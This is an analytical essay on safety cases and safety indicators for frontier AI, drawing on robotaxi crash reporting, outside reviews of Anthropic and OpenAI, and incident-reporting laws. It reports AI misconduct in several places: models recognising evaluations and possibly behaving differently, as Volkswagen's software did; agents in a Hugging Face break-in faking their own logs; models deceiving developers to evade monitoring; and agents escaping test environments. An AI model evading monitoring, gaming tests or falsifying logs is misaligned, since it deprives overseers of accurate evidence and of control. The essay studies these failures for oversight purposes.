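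Monitoring is the part of a safety case that most needs a numerical indicator. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and that reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and one of these researchers had investigated a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra-class models. A safety case that relies on monitoring should therefore give the share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors catch, and specify what will happen if a new model lowers that share. OpenAI has also proposed that all developers pass a shared check on how well people can monitor their models, but the proposal doesn't set a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

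The last two rules in the table aren't indicators and don't need to be, because a safety case will always depend partly on people who can recognise a problem nobody thought to measure. But a leader with a veto would find it easier to refuse a run if the safety case listed in advance the results that would make it fail.

### An invented example of two indicators

In a hypothetical example, a developer has released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer claims in its safety case that the safeguards stop at least 95% of determined attempts to get such help, and it attaches two indicators to this claim.

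| | Staged attacks | Missed bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Successful attacks out of 200 each month | Ways around the safeguards that real users found and the testers had missed |
| Threshold | Breach at 5 | Breach at 1 |
| What it tests | The claim itself | The assumption that the testers are as resourceful as real attackers |
| Evidence | Logs of the attacks, graded by biologists who don't work on the safeguards | Investigations of accounts, reports from bounty hunters and public posts |
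| Response | Within a day, limit detailed laboratory help to verified users until the safeguards pass a new round | Within a day, block the method or apply the same limit, then add it to the staged attacks |

In each staged attack, a tester has ten hours to get the help by any method. The developer needs about a dozen full-time testers to carry out 2,000 hours of these attacks a month.

The claim allows 5% of attempts to succeed, or ten out of 200. The threshold is lower because the developer has to show that the claim is true, instead of waiting for proof that it's false. If exactly 5% of attempts succeeded in the long run, only 2.6% of months would have four or fewer successes. A month with four or fewer is therefore good evidence for the claim.

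This strictness causes false alarms. If the true success rate were 2%, well within the claim, the indicator would still breach in 37% of months. At 1%, it would breach in about 5% of months. A developer that wants few false alarms has to build safeguards about five times as strong as the claim requires, or run more tests.

Suppose two attacks succeed in March, three in April and seven in May. The developer limits laboratory help to verified users the next day, which inconveniences many students and researchers. Its engineers then find that five of the seven successful testers used a new feature that lets the model remember notes from earlier conversations. The filter reads one conversation at a time, so a tester could spread a dangerous request across several. The safety case had assumed that the filter would always read the whole request, and the product team had added the feature without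 knowing about that assumption.

The engineers change the filter to read the notes too. They also correct the argument and add a rule that any feature that changes what the model can remember must go through a new round of attacks before it launches. In the next round, one attack succeeds. If the long-run rate were still seven in 200, the chance of one success or none would be less than 1%. A developer can test a repair by ordering another 200 attacks, whereas a robotaxi company might have to wait for its cars to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to learn as much.

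The second indicator is meant to detect attackers who are more resourceful than the testers, but the developer can count only the methods it learns about.

### An objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the term and the diagrams of safety cases but neglected much of the method. Habli also co-wrote the 2015 proposal that safety cases should change as operating data come in.

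Their main objection is that most proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. These proposals in effect argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test how an engine copes with birds, but their case for the engine also depends on design decisions that made it likely to survive bird strikes. For an AI model, such decisions might include leaving knowledge about weapons out of the training data, or rejecting an architecture that would perform better but make the model's reasoning harder to read.

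Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence rules out attacks nobody has thought of. They would start by listing hazards, then estimate and control the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk and record every step. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

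Relatedly, the AI researcher Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. OpenAI's written dissent would also help with the problem Greenblatt describes, because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side.

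Defenders of the looser approach can reply that the science is too immature for more structure. Buhl and colleagues say that very specific commitments may not suit future models well, because people understand those models poorly and safeguards change quickly. Engineers know why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike, but nobody knows as well which training decisions make a model trustworthy, so a long record of those decisions could look rigorous while proving little.

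Feakins and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the lessons of safety engineering don't depend on the technology. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in aviation and nuclear power. Anyone who drops the methods of those industries loses that justification. This point about consistency holds, although the justification was never very strong, because there is little evidence that safety cases work even in those industries.

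The science is young, so developers have a good excuse for missing evidence. They have less excuse for a poorly structured safety case, because they don't need a mature theory to list hazards, state which claim each test supports, or record who decided to go ahead and why. If a developer doesn't know whether a step in the argument holds, writing it down at least shows reviewers where to look.

OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection about timing, since they apply while the company is still training a model. However, they cover reinforcement learning, which starts after the model has learned most of what it knows. Feakins and colleagues oppose splitting a safety case into a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Tracing the later uses of a misaligned model is one practical way to connect the stages.

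### A model without a fixed operating domain

A robotaxi company can confine its cars to certain streets and keep them off freeways. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. These conditions set the scope of an indicator, so a rate of missed pedestrians covers only pedestrians on the permitted streets in the permitted weather. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of tasks. Buhl and colleagues define its setting by who can use it and how, and they expect many people to use it in open-ended ways.

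An indicator can change when the mix of requests changes, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests in common languages and 8% in rarer ones. If 2% of the harmful requests are in rarer languages, the filter misses 1.14% overall. If that share grows to 20%, the filter misses 2.4%. A developer with a limit of 2% would see a breach and might waste weeks looking for a software fault.

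More seriously, the lower average is misleading because an attacker can choose the language in which the filter is weakest, and the miss rate there was 8% all along. A claim about misuse therefore needs a threshold for the weakest known category as well as for the average, and someone has to keep looking for weaker categories.

Developers can still limit a model's surroundings, even if they can't list its tasks. OpenAI's three stages work somewhat like three operating domains. In research, the model runs in a sealed environment. When staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, a change that OpenAI treats as a large increase in danger. Public release adds users who may want to cause harm. Evidence from one stage doesn't simply carry over to the next, so each review needs its own claims and indicators.

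A safety case could also limit how many agents work together, which tools they can use and how long they run unattended. If testers had studied groups of up to 100 agents, a job with 10,000 would be outside the tested conditions, and the developer would need new evidence before starting it. Software can check these limits automatically, much as a car can check the age of its map. OpenAI already offers some of its most capable tools only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

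The lack of a fixed domain matters less for a weak model. If a model can't help with a biological weapon under any conditions, who uses it and in what language make little difference. Once a model can help, tests of its safeguards are evidence only for conditions similar to the ones the testers tried.

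## Independent review of how indicators are chosen

In the biological weapons example, one company made the claim, chose the indicators, set their thresholds and ran the tests. An outsider could check the measurement (whether the company measured its numbers correctly), the thresholds (whether they are in the right place) and the coverage (whether the company is measuring the right things).

### A fleet that passes on measurement and threshold

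Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars seriously injure at most one cyclist per 50 million km. The company tracks two SPIs, the share of cyclists that the software fails to detect and the share that the cars pass too closely. A reviewer recounts both from the vehicle logs and gets the same figures as the company. The reviewer then checks the thresholds, which the company derived from crash reconstructions. A fleet that stayed within both thresholds would injure about one cyclist per 80 million km while driving, and this fleet stays within them.

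But both indicators concern moving cars. When the cars stop to let passengers out, some passengers open a door in front of a cyclist, which causes one serious injury per 40 million km. The total is then 1/80 + 1/40 = 3/80 serious injuries per million km, or about one per 27 million km, which is nearly twice what the claim allows. Neither indicator would ever breach its threshold. The company needed to count how often doors open when a cyclist is close behind.

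A reviewer needs the logs to check a measurement, and the engineers' reasoning to check a threshold. Checking coverage means thinking of something the engineers missed, so it helps if the reviewer's experience differs from theirs. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method of asking what could make each item in the safety case untrue would be a good start, as would hospital records of injured cyclists. A reviewer can show that an indicator is missing but can never prove that the set is complete.

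Frontier AI developers often don't write down the information a reviewer needs to assess their thresholds. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. They found that such policies often don't state why the company chose its thresholds or how a test result translates into the probability and severity of harm. Without the company's reasons for a threshold, a reviewer can't check them for mistakes. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend that companies justify their thresholds and define in advance what triggers an outside assessment.

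### Assessment under UL 4600

Under UL 4600, an independent assessor checks that the safety case deals with everything on the standard's lists and that its argument and evidence are sound. The assessor can come from an outside firm or a sufficiently independent part of the developer's organisation. Either way, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, which gives an assessor who wants to be hired again some reason to be lenient.

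The assessment covers the choice of SPIs because the standard makes them part of the safety case. In the cyclist example, an assessor reviewing the claims should have asked what supported the claim that passengers can get out without hurting anyone. But the standard prescribes very few measures, such as the two for perception software, so the assessor mostly has no list to compare the developer's SPIs with. They have to judge the developer's argument that its SPIs are sufficient, which Ratiu and colleagues often found missing. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same set of SPIs.

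Some developers have brought in outside assessors. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD assessed Motional's robotaxis before their first driverless tests in Las Vegas, and in 2025 it audited Waymo's safety case programme. The companies' announcements don't show whether TÜV SÜD questioned their choice of SPIs. Waymo's peer-reviewed crash comparisons address only how to measure lagging indicators. The closest thing to a public coverage review is NHTSA's request for the measures Waymo used to assess safety around school buses, but NHTSA sent it after the violations and asked about only one kind of behaviour.

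The United Nations regulation of June 2026 should lead to more outside assessment. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, a government authority or a testing body it appoints will examine the safety case. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the largest robotaxi fleets outside China will still depend on voluntary assessment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

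METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models since October 2025, and these reviews are the best public record of how outside review works in frontier AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report.

A later review was much more critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The models had saturated the tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had given the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed. The more basic problem was that the opinions of a few employees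 had replaced a measurement that no longer worked. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published an updated review that took them into account.

METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Its comments led to minor edits that did not alter the conclusions.

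Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

That doubt makes a good result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would find 90% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would find only 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 8%, so the developer has learned very little. Anthropic could have measured everything in its report correctly and still have learned this little about whether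 its model has such a flaw.

The reviewers' reason for accepting the conclusion will also weaken as the models improve. Anthropic acknowledges this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it expects an early case about misalignment to rely heavily on the model's limited abilities and a later one to need evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's evidence about monitoring and behaviour was not yet strong enough to replace the argument from limited abilities.

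The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone who reviewed only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the August report. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning, but its review isn't independent when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

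In November, METR reviewed the report's section on automated research with much more access, including the private version and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR accepted that the risk was low, but thought that the report had understated the acceleration of research and that the July models might have crossed the threshold. METR made its own estimate of the pace of progress rather than only checking Anthropic's figures, so it could see whether a different indicator led to a different conclusion.

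The extra access gave METR evidence that other researchers can't examine. The accompanying assessment lists which important evidence METR could discuss and which it could not, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

Five days after this review, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but it cited its own expectations, so it is hard to judge how much METR influenced the decision.

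### Models that recognise tests

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. This concern has since become more serious. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

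A model that considers that it may be in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. But an alignment test score is only useful as an indicator if the model would behave in much the same way when it didn't suspect a test. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. At the same confidence level, 40 tests without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate of up to 7.2%. The true number of tests without suspicion may be even lower than 40, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

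Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently under test than on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars' software detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls in full during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test failed because it covered only conditions that the software could detect. The legal limit was reasonable, and a reviewer who repeated the laboratory test would have got the same low reading.

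Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on public roads. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers. One Volkswagen exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The European Union had already been preparing an on-road test, and from September 2017 it required new types of car to pass one. The test was lenient at first, allowing cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but regulators were now measuring the on-road emissions they cared about.

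The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect the test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no piece of code to remove. A car also produces exhaust on every trip, so a drive of an hour or two is enough to measure it, but a model might seriously misbehave in one job out of a million. The equivalent of an on-road test is therefore to monitor a very large amount of real work, but the AI Security Institute finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

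The 96% figure also needs to be accompanied by a measure of whether the model can tell tests from real use. Volkswagen's trick worked because the software could tell the laboratory from the road. If a model suspects it is being tested just as often during ordinary work, it can't separate the two, and its test results are a better guide to its behaviour in use. A developer could measure how often the model voices suspicion in tests and in a sample of real tasks. The gap between the two rates could serve as an SPI for the claim that the tests represent real use. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and measuring this gap would show how much that limitation matters.

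### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access, it argues, can report conclusions instead. It wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work on site and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter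 as well as access.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but it makes less sense when assessors find that a safety argument is weak.

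In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to a coverage review. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI runs after training to find deception, manipulation and cheating. The team can read some of those tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, safety case documents and the unedited reasoning of a few models.

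The terms restrict the review. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The list of declined requests may be one of the more informative parts of the public report, because it will show what the reviewers wanted to examine but couldn't.

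The rule about internal models is the most damaging of these restrictions, because one such model played a part in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests would miss similar behaviour in another internal model, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public would not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. This comes close to an on-road test, because the team will examine real use inside the company as well as evaluations. The team can also publicly explain the limits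 it worked under.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't provide the employee-level access that Altman pledged, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to act. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. This difference matters more for checking what the indicators cover than for checking how they are measured. A reviewer can recalculate a test result from the files the company hands over, but finding out what the company forgot to measure usually requires the freedom to look around, read things nobody thought relevant and ask staff what worries them.

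Reviewers who spend months inside a company may come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating the reviewers, or having one team read the files without ever visiting, would help with this. Some reviewers may also hope for a job at the company. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods that deal with this problem.

### Reviews that companies must have

All of these projects are voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review in one case, when a Risk Report covers a model above the research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees without shares in the company) can each decide that the redactions go that far. The trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers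 may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's survival should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's November 10 declaration triggers this rule, because Anthropic defines the condition by whether a particular model crosses the threshold, and the declaration didn't concern a particular model. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a full review is still optional for the next Risk Report, which is due by February. That argument would look odd, though, since METR already has a team in the building.

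Under the policy, Anthropic also asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information to assess the "identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, and where they disagree. Reviewers can object that Anthropic overlooked a risk, but Anthropic doesn't ask about that directly. The executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, and it should, because a missing indicator is much easier to add before the tests than after a decision that relied on them.

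Illinois will be the first American state to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on the standard the auditors use. Auditors who only check whether a company followed its own published framework can catch a skipped test or a misreported result. They would have no reason to object to a framework that leaves out an important danger, as long as the company followed it.

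The table shows which questions each arrangement deals with. The entries for Illinois assume audits of this narrower kind.

| Arrangement | Measurement | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Only from Anthropic's own report | Whether the risk was low | Yes, and METR doubted the methods |
| METR's November review | Yes, with internal data | Whether the models had crossed it | Yes, through METR's own estimate |
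| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Not part of the stated task | Yes, for alignment tests after training |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Not part of the stated task | Yes, for attempts to undermine control |
| Full review under Anthropic's policy | Yes | If the reviewer raises it | If the reviewer raises it |
| Yearly review of Anthropic's procedures | No | No | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes | No | No |

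Thresholds get the least attention, even though the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify them. METR judged whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, which is a separate question from whether the threshold was in the right place. An outside reviewer responsible for approving threshold changes could have asked Anthropic to explain the July rewording before it took effect.

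Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a specific claim and an agreed way to test it, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, because the field can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on private judgement. This is a good argument against treating a reviewer's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one against private review, since METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring came from examples that the public never saw.

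Companies could publish their lists of claims and indicators much more easily than the evidence for them. In driving, an outsider with such a list could have noticed that no indicator covered car doors. In AI, a full list of what a company monitors would also show attackers what it doesn't monitor, and future models might learn the list from their training data. That is a reason to show some entries only to reviewers. It doesn't apply to indicators such as the pace of research or the time staff need to stop a job, because knowing that the company measures them doesn't help anyone evade them.

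## Incident reports as a substitute for crash data

An outside reviewer can judge a company's indicators better with a record of what has gone wrong in use. For automated vehicles, much of that record comes from reports that companies must file under a federal order NHTSA first issued in 2021. Frontier AI developers now also have reporting duties under American state laws and a European code.

### What the federal crash order collects

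The latest version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the 106 companies it currently names, and covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance systems that need a person to keep watching the road. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through its end. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash just because the system handed control to a person right before impact. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if someone alleges that its sudden braking made another car hit a cyclist.

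A company has five calendar days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Other crashes must be reported by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage must be reported only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle.

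The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of an incident, which can come from a news story or an unverified complaint. Companies used to have one day to report deaths and hospital cases. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency relaxed that deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later.

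NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without exact dates or full vehicle identification numbers. Companies can ask it to keep three other details confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An outside safety engineer would want all three. With the version, the engineer could check whether crashes cluster in one release. Knowing whether the car was within its domain would show whether the safety case covered the conditions.

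NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year, 2,810 of them on the five-day schedule. Readers can't calculate crash rates from these counts because companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. If one company reports 40 crashes in 40 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, the second crashes five times as often per mile but looks safer in the published counts, with a quarter as many crashes.

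Trends are also hard to interpret. The $1,000 limit took effect in June 2025, so a fall in reported minor crashes after that date may reflect only the new rule. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. This matters most for driver assistance, since private owners may never tell the manufacturer about a crash.

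Several commenters on the order this year asked for more data, including mileage and near misses. NHTSA declined, saying that the order is an early warning of defects and not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The agency can request mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a single report of a robotaxi driving around a school bus was enough to start an inquiry. But reports without mileage are much less helpful for judging whether a fleet is getting safer. Waymo's crash comparisons are possible because Waymo publishes its own mileage.

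A monthly mileage figure would add little to the cost. NHTSA estimates that the whole programme, which receives about 9,600 reports a year including those on driver assistance, costs roughly $2.4 million in staff time. Virginia's transport department, VDOT, pointed out in its comment that California already collects mileage alongside incident reports. NHTSA also plans a separate rule on assessing automated driving. According to the entry published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA will identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", which would mean both leading and lagging indicators.

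### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis puts the scale of a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

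New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The European Union's code of practice defines serious incidents more broadly. They include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

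| Scheme | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | A crash with the system on, above a low damage limit | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Most of each report, monthly |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary |
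| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the type | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The code requires no publication |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first prominent test of the American definition. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions the same month and found it uncertain whether the incident met each one. Public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was small.

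California's emergency office was firmer. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office gave this answer before outside investigators publicly reported, later that month, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

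The definition's main weakness is that a developer must establish whether the model was deceptive and what the event implies about catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report. Answering those questions takes an investigation, and Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information. The crash order avoids the problem by relying on facts that a company can establish in minutes, such as whether an airbag went off, and by requiring a report even if the crash is only alleged. An equivalent trigger for AI might be any unauthorised connection from a test environment to the internet, regardless of why the model made it.

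Even a report that California does receive may contain little. The law, as posted on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to say how long the incident went unnoticed or how active the model was at the time. European signatories have to do more. They must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

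No American state has an official count of AI incidents yet. New York's reporting requirement hasn't taken effect, and California will begin publishing its summaries by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from developers and the public but shows no totals. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

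If the first summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing qualified, or nobody reported. Until 2025, NHTSA required companies to file a report every month even if they had nothing new. It dropped the rule to save work, but applying the rule to a handful of AI developers would take little work. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and they could include a signed statement that no incident had occurred.

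Several proposals would expand what developers report. Arnold and Llerena would include model theft and loss of control even when they cause no harm, and any event that reveals unexpected dangerous abilities or a security failure. They also want much more detailed reports, and would let agencies set the contents by rule and investigate serious events. To limit the burden, they would allow more time for reports on less urgent events. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and says that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

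### What an AI incident rate would need

An incident rate needs a definition that every developer applies the same way, a measure of exposure, and a known chance of detecting each incident. The choice of exposure measure can decide whether the record appears to improve or get worse. This could happen, for example, to a developer that counts the times its agents get out of a test environment.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
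|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes | 10 | 15 | Up 50% |
| Test runs | 200 | 240 | Up 20% |
| Agent hours | 2 million | 10 million | Up 400% |
| Escapes per 100 runs | 5 | 6.25 | Up 25% |
| Escapes per million agent hours | 5 | 1.5 | Down 70% |

The developer could truthfully announce a 70% improvement while a larger share of its runs ended in an escape. If the claim in the safety case is that a run stays contained from start to finish, the rate per run is the way to test it. A rate per agent hour would suit a claim about agents that work unsupervised for customers, where each further hour gives them new chances to do harm. But an hour spent summarising documents is much less dangerous than an hour with the passwords to a company's servers, so the developer would need separate rates for different kinds of work.

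Queries are the easiest unit to count but the worst for measuring deliberate misuse. If the number of ordinary users of a chatbot doubles and the number of attackers stays the same, successful attacks per query fall by half, even though no one is safer. The right denominator is the number of attempts at misuse, but these are hard to count because attackers try to make them look like ordinary queries. For a developer's own research, training runs are a natural unit, though one run may involve a few agents for an hour and another may involve thousands for weeks.

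A developer whose monitoring improves from catching 20% of incidents to catching 60% will report three times as many, even if its models behave as before. A regulator who treated the rise as a sign of danger would penalise the developer for improving its monitoring. One remedy is to plant known incidents and measure what share the monitors catch.

Another remedy is to compare the results of two detection methods, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. If automated monitoring finds 20 incidents, a separate review of network records finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the methods found 25, so about five were missed. The estimate assumes that incidents missed by one method are no more likely to be missed by the other. An agent that alters its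 logs might evade both, and the true total would then be higher.

Public databases currently come closest to a shared record. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors have built since 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news stories about AI incidents and hazards. Both cover events ranging from car crashes to faked videos, and one entry may describe a single accident while another covers a long series of scams.

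Neither database measures exposure. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If use of AI tripled in that year, incidents per use fell by about half. The rise could also come from journalists' growing interest in AI, since events that nobody writes about seldom enter either database.

This dependence on publicity is most damaging for incidents inside AI companies. Mission Local reports that agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and that the public learned of OpenAI's connection only months later, through Reuters. Until then, a search of the news could not have attributed the incident to OpenAI. The databases are more useful for finding types of failure that a developer hasn't considered. An engineer listing what could make each claim in a safety case untrue can look through them for examples without needing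 an incident rate.

### Ten releases without a catastrophe

Better reporting could give usable rates for common incidents, but not for catastrophes. The formula that produced 275 million miles for road deaths also works for model releases. If n independent releases each have the same chance p of leading to a catastrophe, and none does, the highest value of p still possible at 95% confidence is:

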